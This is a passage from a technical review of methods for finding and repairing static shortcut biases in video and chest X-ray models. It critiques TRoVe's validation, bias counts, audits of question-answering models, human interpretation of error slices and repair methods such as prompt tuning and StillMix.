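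The confidence part of the check is much weaker. Varma and colleagues compare the model's highest confidence on a still frame with random guessing, which is 0.25% for 400 labels. No model could fail this comparison, because 400 probabilities that add up to one can't all be below 0.25%. In the tree case, confidence on frames with and without trees differed by only 3 points. The highest confidence may also be for any label, including the correct one. The probability of "climbing tree" on each kind of frame would have been more informative.

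The six cases are also illustrations rather than a random sample. TRoVe returned 511 biases for the seven models, and nobody has published how many of them would pass even this check.

### Severe pneumonia that is getting better

A patient can look very ill on an X-ray and still be better than a week earlier. A model that relied mostly on the severity of the disease, and little on how it had changed, would classify such a patient as worse, and a doctor who trusted that result might change a treatment that was working.

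Bannur, Hyland and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Exploit Temporal Structure for Biomedical Vision-Language Processing*, built BioViL-T specifically to compare a scan with an earlier one. They trained it on 174,100 scans with their reports, and 118,800 of these also had an earlier scan. In TRoVe's results, the model is 16.7 points less accurate on pairs of scans that show improvement but also have signs of severe pneumonia, which are disease in both lungs, medical devices and low lung volumes.

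This result comes from very little data. The benchmark, MS-CXR-T, has 237 pairs for pneumonia, and only about 19 (8%) are labeled "improving". If half of the 19 showed the severe signs, a single different answer would change the gap by about ten points. Bannur and colleagues suggest that there are few improving pairs because doctors order another X-ray more often when a patient is stable or deteriorating than when the patient is getting better.

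It would also help to know which of the two scans shows the signs. If the earlier scan looks severe and the later one doesn't, severity is evidence of improvement, and a model that answers "worsening" is wrong on an easy comparison. If both look severe and the second is only slightly better, the pair is hard for anyone to judge. Bannur and colleagues had a radiologist relabel part of the benchmark without seeing the original labels, and BioViL-T did worse on pairs where the two sets of labels disagreed. If severe cases are also the ambiguous ones, the gap could come from difficulty, without any shortcut. Comparing only the pairs the radiologists agreed on would help settle this.

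BioViL-T can use the comparison with the earlier scan when it completes a report. In another experiment, Bannur and colleagues hid single words in the reports and measured how well the model could fill them in with and without that scan. Removing it made words such as "improving" and "unchanged" much harder to predict but had no consistent effect on other kinds of words. The model could still rely too much on severity when it chooses between two labels.

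Varma and colleagues left out the third label in MS-CXR-T, "stable", which applies to a quarter of the pneumonia pairs. Including it would have made the still-image test much easier to interpret, because "stable" is the correct answer when the model sees the same scan twice, and a confident prediction of "worsening" would be wrong.

### What the number of biases measures

Varma and colleagues also compare models by the number of biases TRoVe finds. They ran it on four models that were trained on single images and classify a video by averaging the embeddings of its frames. TRoVe found an average of 134.5 biases per model in this group, compared with 84.5 for the six video models.

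| Model | Type | Biases on Kinetics400 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Single images | 195 |
| SigLIP | Single images | 140 |
| CLIP RN50 | Single images | 111 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Single images | 92 |
| ViCLIP, two sizes | Video | 104 and 116 |
| VideoCLIP-XL | Video | 104 |
| XCLIP-B/32 | Video | 81 |
| XCLIP-B/16 | Video | 66 |
| XCLIP-L/14 | Video | 36 |

The single-image models have more biases on average than the video models, as expected, but the two groups overlap. Single-image models ignore frame order, so if the count measured reliance on static features, all four should have more biases than every video model. But CLIP ViT-L/14, a single-image model, has fewer biases than three of the six video models.

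The count also depends on how many errors a model makes. TRoVe keeps a feature only if accuracy on the label is at least 10 points lower when the feature is present. If a model gets every video with a label right, there is no gap. If it gets only 8% right when the feature is absent, accuracy can't fall by 10 points. Labels with middling accuracy leave the most room for gaps, both real ones and chance ones in small groups.

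Varma and colleagues note that the number of biases found depends strongly on the number of classes and the size of the dataset. TRoVe had about 25 videos, or about 200 frames, for each Kinetics400 label. Those frames could belong to as many as 200 clusters, which allows up to 80,000 combinations of cluster and label across the 400 labels. The pneumonia task has 11 clusters and two labels, so it allows at most 22 combinations. BioViL-T's four biases are therefore a much larger share of the possible combinations than the 116 found for a ViCLIP model.

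They also observe that larger models in the same family tend to have fewer biases. XCLIP fits this trend, with 66 biases in the B/16 version and 36 in the L/14 version. The ViCLIP result is unclear because the appendix lists ViCLIP-B twice, with 104 biases and with 116. One of these figures must belong to the larger ViCLIP-L, which fits the trend only if its count is 104. Varma and colleagues point out that larger models make fewer errors anyway, which would lower the count even if they relied on scenery as much as smaller ones. That may be what happened with InternVL3 in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, where the larger model named the background's action about as often as the smaller one.

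Agreement between models on particular labels could be more informative than the totals. TRoVe found biases for "sneezing" and "cracking neck" in all six video models, and none for 185 other labels, including "training dog" and "dancing ballet". If the biases had fallen on labels at random, even one label would be very unlikely to show a bias in all six models. Both actions are short, small movements that a few frames can easily miss, so the models may all have trouble detecting them, whether or not they share a shortcut.

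The two ViCLIP models have 33 affected labels in common, but two random lists of 104 and 116 labels out of 400 would share about 30, so chance could explain most of the overlap. Chance would explain less of it if the lists were shorter, which is possible because one label can have several biases.

### The same search on other datasets

Varma and colleagues ran TRoVe again for VideoCLIP-XL on Kinetics600, which has 600 actions, and found 149 biases, compared with 104 on Kinetics400. The highest-ranked bias again paired trees with "swinging on something", and a new one linked trampolines to errors on "backflip (human)". The researchers take the agreement between the two runs as a sign that TRoVe is reliable. But Kinetics600 is roughly an enlarged version of Kinetics400, so the same clips may have produced the tree result both times.

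Parent and colleagues ran a more independent check of SPELUNKA, the caption-based search. They took 15 significant associations between the word "person" and features such as smiling or a tie, all found in one face dataset, and measured them again in a different dataset. Fourteen had the same direction in both. A similar test for TRoVe would use videos of swinging from a source unrelated to Kinetics.

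On Something-Something V2, TRoVe found only 14 biases for VideoCLIP-XL. This dataset has 174 labels, such as "pushing something from left to right", and its creators designed it so that a single frame would not reveal the correct label. Varma and colleagues therefore expected few shortcuts. The correct label was among the model's top five answers only 18.1% of the time, which they attribute to general limitations in its reasoning.

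The low accuracy could also explain the low count, since many labels probably had too few correct answers to show a gap of 10 points. Finding only 14 biases therefore doesn't establish that VideoCLIP-XL rarely uses static features on such videos. Ahn and colleagues' experiments with drawers, bottles and other objects showed that models can infer a movement from an object even when the labels describe movements.

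### Audits of models that write answers

All the models in TRoVe's study are contrastive, while many of today's video systems write answers to questions. Several audits in 2026 tested such systems for shortcuts, mostly in the text. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento et al., 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about traffic accidents, where an answer from general knowledge could be dangerously wrong. Each model answered the same questions with and without the video. The table shows averages over the four models.

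| Benchmark | Guessing | Without video | With video | Change from adding video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20% | 53.3% | 48.6% | −4.6 points |
| AccidentBench | 25% | 30.0% | 33.1% | +3.1 points |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25% | 30.9% | 42.7% | +11.8 points |
| VRU-Accident | 25% | 46.9% | 62.6% | +15.7 points |

On MM-AU, all four models did better without the video. Showing one of them more frames, up to 256, lowered its accuracy further. Every question in this benchmark asks for the cause of the accident, and one standard answer is correct 234 times, so a model can do well by choosing answers that sound typical. The problem is mainly in the benchmark, since the same models clearly gained from the video on VRU-Accident.

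Korkut and colleagues also score individual questions:

shortcut score = T − V

T is high when models answer correctly and confidently without visual input. Each correct model contributes 1 minus the normalised entropy of its answer, and wrong models contribute zero. The normalised entropy is 0 when all the probability is on one option and 1 when it is spread evenly. V is the average increase in the probability of the right answer when a model gets the video, divided by 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of options.

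Suppose, as an invented example, that a question has five options and two of three text-only models answer it correctly, with entropies of 0.4 and 0.2. Then T = (0.6 + 0.8 + 0)/3 = 0.47. If the video raises the probability of the right answer by 0.08 on average, V = 0.08/0.8 = 0.10, and the shortcut score is 0.47 − 0.10 = 0.37. Korkut and colleagues removed questions with scores above 0.1, which cut MM-AU from 2,453 questions to 836. For a model not used in the scoring, the effect of adding video rose from −0.2 to +7.4 points.

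Like TRoVe, this method combines a measure of performance with a measure of what the model needs to answer, but it looks for questions rather than visual features. The remaining gain from video might come from a single frame that shows a truck across the road. Korkut and colleagues also warn that the same question's score could change with a different set of models.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MoHallBench*, came closer to testing static features. They asked ten open video language models about actions that were likely from the objects or the setting but did not happen in the video. To choose the tempting actions, they counted how often each verb occurs with each object in Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities. A tempting verb had to be frequent with the object and also have a positive value of

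PMI = log(P(verb | object) / P(verb))

Suppose, hypothetically, that "opening" makes up 60% of actions with a drawer but only 10% of all actions. The PMI between "drawer" and "opening" is then log 6, or about 1.8. If "holding" makes up 30% of both groups, its PMI is zero, because the presence of a drawer makes holding neither more nor less likely. The correct actions in these tests were among the less common ones for the object. Models that recognised real actions well often also accepted actions that weren't in the video, and stronger associations led to more of these errors.

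This is useful evidence that objects and scenes also mislead models that write answers. However, the associations come from counts of labelled objects and scenes, not from a particular model's errors, so the benchmark would not detect a model's reliance on the lighting or on a logo in the corner.

Other audits also start from a fixed list of possible failures. Sethuraman and colleagues used five types of stress test, and *CCTVBench* (2026) sorts errors on traffic questions into four types, such as failing to recognise an event that the video shows. *Perception Without Engagement* (2026) tested 17 multimodal models on finding the causes of events and concluded that they largely ignored the video and relied on expectations from text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* (2026) compares a model's internal states on a full video with its states on the question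 alone and on short clips. The clips can reveal that a model reacts to part of a video, but each contains several consecutive frames, so the model may be reacting to movement.

Some methods automatically search for unknown weaknesses in models that answer questions about images. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for misleading cues in multimodal language models, and its results pair baby pacifiers with teething toys and fountain pens with ink bottles. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a second model to find questions that the model being tested gets wrong. Neither method looks for static features that replace evidence of change in a video.

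*CheXTemporal* tests models on five kinds of change between repeated medical scans, using pairs in which radiologists marked the diseased regions on both scans. It found that current models have limited ability to follow and locate these changes. Like the reversed-scan test in CheXthought, this test can show that a model fails to judge change, but not which feature of the scans caused the failure.

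As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a search for unnamed static features in a video language model, or in a model that writes answers about scans taken over time. TRoVe could probably be adapted for multiple-choice questions. Korkut and colleagues already compute a probability for each written option, so a developer could give the model a single repeated frame and record the probability of its wrong answer. The developer would also need to subtract the probability of that answer with no video, because a language model may favor an answer such as "climbing tree" without any visual input. Free-form answers are harder because the same mistake can be worded in many ways, and someone would first have to decide which wordings count as the same error.

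## What people do with the findings, and whether repairs work

A search like TRoVe produces a set of pictures and the label that the model gets wrong. Someone then has to describe what the pictures share, so that a developer can ask a film crew for, say, more clips of people swinging near trees. The crew could not work from a cluster number alone. The description is a guess about the model, and it can be wrong even when the search has worked.

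### Whether people describe the weakness correctly

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this step with 15 computer science students who had some machine learning experience. The model detected objects in everyday photographs. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied 20 slices, or groups of images, from its results on airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For comparison, another 20 groups contained random images that the model had got wrong. Each student saw 12 groups without knowing where they came from. For each group, the student looked at 20 images, described one kind of picture on which the model does badly, and marked the images that fitted the description.

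This produced 180 hypotheses. To check each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the same object by similarity to the description, then picked out up to 40 that really matched. The hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. They checked 136 hypotheses this way and found too few matching images for the other 44. They also tried two variations, one that used all photographs of the object for comparison and one that also ranked the images differently.

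| Images shown | Correct, main check | Correct, all photographs for comparison | Correct, different ranking as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

Domino beat random errors by a statistically significant margin in all three versions, and PlaneSpot did so in none. The order of the methods is more reliable than the percentages, since Domino's score ranges from 53% to 89% depending on the check. The tests probably overstate the certainty somewhat, because they treat every hypothesis as independent, although three students described each group and each student described several groups.

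The same four researchers had created PlaneSpot, which found more planted slices than Domino in their SpotCheck tests. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot in the main check was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but it suggests that finding more slices does not necessarily help people understand the model better.

The 44 unchecked hypotheses also matter. Descriptions of rare situations are the hardest to check because few pictures match them, and these situations are often the ones a developer most needs to know about.

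### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Students found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random errors. On average, their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 images, compared with 9 for random errors. Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between how many images a description fitted and whether the hypothesis was correct. Of the hypotheses that fitted at least 15 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about slices from the two methods.

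They explain this by how the methods choose images. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 80 of 100 swinging clips with trees and on 80 of 100 without them, so trees make no difference to its accuracy. A search for similar-looking errors might return the 20 misclassified clips with trees, which all fit the description "swinging near trees". The user can't tell from these clips that trees make no difference, because the search leaves out the 80 clips with trees that the model got right.

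TRoVe is less exposed to this problem because it forms its clusters without using errors and then counts every video in the class, whether or not the model classified it correctly. But it still picks the worst results from hundreds of clusters, and a description may cover more than the cluster does. If the cluster contains only dark woodland and someone calls it "trees", the model may still do well on trees in a sunny park. The remedy is to measure accuracy on all the examples that fit the description. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool for collecting these examples. GH-ESD, the method by Zhang and colleagues that starts from written hypotheses, also tests each hypothesis on both correct and incorrect cases.

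Students also disagreed about what they saw. All three descriptions of a slice meant the same thing for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, and all three differed for 30%. Everyone described one slice as broccoli on pizza, but most slices could be described in several ways. In a pilot study that didn't limit people to one description per slice, they often combined two groups, such as giraffes in silhouette and giraffes beside another striped animal, so some slices may mix two weaknesses.

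The disagreement can be useful. If three people separately describe a TRoVe cluster as "trees", "ropes" and "children outdoors", the team has three hypotheses to test and is less likely to settle on the first plausible one. Several students asked to see more images while forming their hypotheses. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people counterexamples, which here would be clips with trees that the model gets right.

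### Later tools and studies with video

Earlier work mostly didn't check conclusions on new images. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020) included a study with 14 machine-learning practitioners, but Johnson and colleagues point out that nobody verified the practitioners' conclusions.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive tool that groups an object detector's errors, explains each group in words and lets users search for examples of their own hypotheses. Six specialists in driver assistance and autonomous driving tried it and liked it, and some noticed faulty labels in the data. However, Yan and colleagues did not score the specialists' conclusions for correctness, and some of the tool's explanations were wrong. One explanation was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when it had more likely detected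 only part of the dog.

One specialist wondered whether snow caused errors and searched for cars in snowy weather. The resulting group had five false detections and eight missed cars. Its precision (the share of detections that were really cars) was 0.38 and its recall (the share of cars detected) was 0.27, which implies only three correct detections. The tool searches only errors and then adds correct detections that closely resemble them, so low scores are likely whatever the weather. The same problem misled Johnson and colleagues' students.

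*Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) describes an experiment in which people used a system to answer yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, then predicted when it would be right or wrong. The experiment concerned explanations of individual answers, not a search for shared errors, but the prediction task would suit TRoVe well. One group could see TRoVe's clusters and another a random selection of errors, and both could then predict the model's answers to new clips. Nobody appears to have published such a study.

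### Repairing a flagged cluster

A repair can serve as a second test of a finding if the experiment compares it with a similar repair aimed at something irrelevant. For example, if trees cause a model's errors on clips of swinging, only the repair aimed at trees should correct those errors.

Varma and colleagues repaired three video models by changing only the text that the models compare with each video. They used CoOp, an existing method that replaces the words around a label, such as "a video of a person", with numbers that training can adjust. For each flagged cluster, they trained a separate set of these prompts on all the labelled videos with at least one frame in the cluster. If the clustering model places any frame of a new video in a flagged cluster, the system uses that cluster's prompts. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary sentences.

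The repair takes little compute because it leaves the model's weights fixed. The video embeddings therefore stay the same, so the repair can't add information about movement that they lack. If the embeddings of swinging and climbing clips already differ slightly, new prompts can make better use of the difference. Otherwise, the prompts can only raise the score of "swinging on something" for every clip with trees, which would correct swinging clips but cause errors on climbing ones.

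The next table shows the results on videos not used in the search or the training. As before, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages and counts.

| Model | Affected labels | All flagged videos | Net change in correct answers, affected labels | Net change, other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% → 94.4% of 89 | 82.2% → 86.7% of 669 | +38 | −8 |
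| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% → 95.8% of 95 | 73.4% → 77.7% of 831 | +48 | −12 |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% → 96.9% of 98 | 77.1% → 80.7% of 866 | +25 | +6 |

Varma and colleagues report improvements of up to 111%, which is ViCLIP-B's relative gain on the affected labels. Across all its flagged videos, the gain was 4.3 points. The groups of videos are also small, especially for the highest-ranked features. For ViCLIP-B's top five features, accuracy on the affected labels rose from 21.1% to 89.5%, or from 4 correct videos out of 19 to 17.

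### What else could explain the gain

A crude rule could produce similar numbers. Suppose that whenever a frame falls into a flagged cluster, a program adds the affected label to the model's list of five answers and drops the fifth answer to make room. Accuracy on the affected label would be 100%, whatever happened in the video. Other videos would go from correct to incorrect only if their right label had been in fifth place. ViCLIP-B gained 48 correct answers on affected labels and lost 12 on the rest, which is about what one would expect from such a rule.

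When only the model's first answer counts, this trick has much greater drawbacks, and the results differ between models. ViCLIP-B's accuracy on affected labels rose from 24.2% to 62.1%. It also got 29 more of the other videos right, so its new prompts must have done more than favour the affected labels. VideoCLIP-XL rose from 18.0% to 61.8% but got 25 fewer of the other videos right. ViCLIP-L rose from 23.5% to 63.3% and got the same number of other videos right as before.

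Even ViCLIP-B's result does not show that TRoVe had found a shortcut. The new prompts were trained on labelled Kinetics videos, while the original model used only stock sentences. Such training could improve accuracy on almost any difficult group of videos.

A successful repair does not confirm that static shortcuts were the main problem. On Something-Something V2, the repair raised VideoCLIP-XL's accuracy on the affected labels from 7.3% to 97.6%, the largest gain in the paper. But Varma and colleagues attribute the model's errors on that dataset to weak reasoning, not static shortcuts, so the repair can work well even where shortcuts are probably not the main problem.

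For a fair control, the researchers could train prompts the same way on clusters that TRoVe did not flag, matched for size and for the model's accuracy on the chosen label. If those labels improved just as much, the gain would come from the extra training. The researchers could also count how often the repaired model answers "swinging on something" when the video shows another action, and they could show it a frozen frame from a climbing clip. If it now answered "swinging on something" with confidence, the repair would have replaced one static shortcut with another.

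Yan and colleagues included a simpler control when they repaired a person detector. The specialists had picked eight problem groups, including people in boats, people inside vehicles, and infants. The researchers collected similar pictures from the training data and trained the detector on them for one more round. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, rose from 0.754 to 0.788 or 0.785, depending on how they chose the pictures. When they used the original data for the extra round, the score fell to 0.727, so extra training alone did not cause the gain. However, they evidently measured the score on the same validation images in which the specialists had found the problems. They also did not try the same procedure with eight random groups.

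### Repairs that need no search

Other repairs try to weaken static shortcuts in general, without first finding out which ones a model has. StillMix is the method for which Li and colleagues selected still frames by confidence. During training, it blends these frames into other videos:

mixed video = λ × original video + (1 − λ) × one still frame, repeated

λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The video keeps its original label, so a video of someone walking might have a faint golf course laid over it and still be labeled "walking". Because the same still frame appears with many different labels, it stops predicting any of them.

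FAME, an older method, instead cuts out the moving foreground and places it on other backgrounds. Li and colleagues compared the two on Kinetics, using the edited videos described earlier and ARAS, the collection of real actions in rare scenes. These are the results for Swin-T.

| Training | Ordinary videos | New background | New background, frozen | Right only when moving | Rare real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
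| No repair | 74.0% | 41.7% | 18.2% | 25.9% | 60.2% |
| FAME | 73.8% | 48.8% | 21.3% | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| StillMix | 73.9% | 44.1% | 5.5% | 39.4% | 62.5% |

FAME helped most with new backgrounds, but it also raised accuracy on videos of frozen people. Li and colleagues conclude that it works partly by making the model rely more on static features of the foreground. This is plausible, since clothing and equipment still predict the action after the background has changed. But Swin-T's accuracy on frozen videos was 44% of its accuracy on moving ones both before and after FAME, so the model may instead have become better at recognising people on strange backgrounds. The evidence that it relies more on the foreground is stronger on HMDB51, where the same ratio rose from 47% to 52%. With TSM on UCF101, FAME slightly lowered accuracy on frozen videos.

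StillMix reduced accuracy on frozen videos by more than two thirds, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, and added about 8% to the training time. Part of this success may come from training on similar input, because StillMix teaches a model to disregard repeated still frames, which is what a frozen video consists of. On the rare real scenes, which are a more independent test, StillMix gained about two points with both Swin-T and TSM, although each Kinetics figure comes from a single training run.

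Zhou and colleagues measured the drawbacks of several other repairs to the video classifier Slow-Only, using 50 Kinetics actions and test videos with swapped backgrounds.

| Version of Slow-Only | Ordinary videos | Swapped: person's action | Swapped: background's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 49.9% | 9.6% | 23.4% |
| Sees only the person | 23.5% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Sees the whole video and the cut-out person | 52.2% | 12.8% | 20.4% |
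| Sees the whole video, trained with extra swapped backgrounds | 46.6% | 14.7% | 14.4% |
| Sees both, trained with extra swapped backgrounds | 39.7% | 24.3% | 7.7% |

Removing the background almost eliminated the background error but halved ordinary accuracy. Much of the lost information was legitimate evidence, such as the water around a swimmer. Showing the model each video both with and without its background improved every score slightly, though the extra network this requires may explain part of the improvement. Feeding the original video to both networks could test this.

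Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on where people use the model. Training with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on ordinary videos and raised it by 5.1 points on swapped ones. If every error matters equally, the repair is worthwhile only when more than 40% of the videos have a misleading background. It could be worthwhile at a much lower share if it prevents rare errors that injure people.

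Users of a closed model can't retrain it, but they can change their instructions. In Zhou and colleagues' five-option test, telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person lowered its background error from 51.4% to 47.0%. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write 20 instructions, using each one's results to improve the next. The best lowered the background error to 41.6% and raised the share of correct answers from 39.1% to 46.7%.

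Small differences in wording changed the results. Two prompts that both asked what the person was doing, based only on the person's actions and not the surroundings, had background errors of 43.6% and 47.7%. Zhou and colleagues did not test the prompts on ordinary videos, so we don't know whether they reduce accuracy there. A model that follows an instruction to ignore the background may lose useful evidence, as Slow-Only did when it was shown only the person.

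### From a finding to a release decision

Before release, a team needs labelled sequences from the kind of place where people will use the model, with enough exceptions to reveal a shortcut. It also needs enough access to the model to run its chosen method. Domino requires only the model's answers, while TRoVe also requires the model's embeddings and probabilities. The team must also set aside a test set that it doesn't use to search for the shortcut, name the feature or make the repair.

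The fresh test set has to be fairly large. If a model is right on 90% of swinging clips without trees and 70% of those with them, the team needs about 60 clips of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap is only 10 points, it needs about 200 of each. The Kinetics400 validation set has only about 50 videos for the whole class. For BioViL-T, if 8% of pneumonia scan pairs show improvement and half of those have signs of severe pneumonia, the team would have to collect about 1,500 pairs to get 60 improving pairs with the severe signs and 60 without.

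If the gap appears again in new data, the team can collect examples that break the correlation, such as more swinging clips with trees, and retrain the model. The team should then repeat the search, because the retrained model may have learned a different shortcut. Acting on a wrong description can waste this effort, and Johnson and colleagues warn that it may make the model worse on other groups.

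A team that cannot retrain the model can restrict its use. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company whose model misses stop signs in snow. The company could delay its launch in snowy regions because it knows where it snows. For video, a team could use TRoVe's clusters to flag clips for human review instead of to switch prompts. ViCLIP-B's top 20 features flagged 831 test videos, or about 8% of the test set if it was half of the Kinetics400 validation set. The model's top five answers missed the right label in about 220 of these, so a reviewer would find a serious error in about one in four flagged clips.

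Restricting a model's use is less attractive when the affected cases matter most. A hospital gains little from a model that tracks pneumonia but cannot be trusted with severe cases. If the team has no repair that works on new scans, and too few scans to test one, it has good reason to delay the release.

Other tests are still needed when a search finds nothing. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security" while their models fail on slices that the search missed. They recommend that developers still run standard evaluations on representative test sets with accurate labels.
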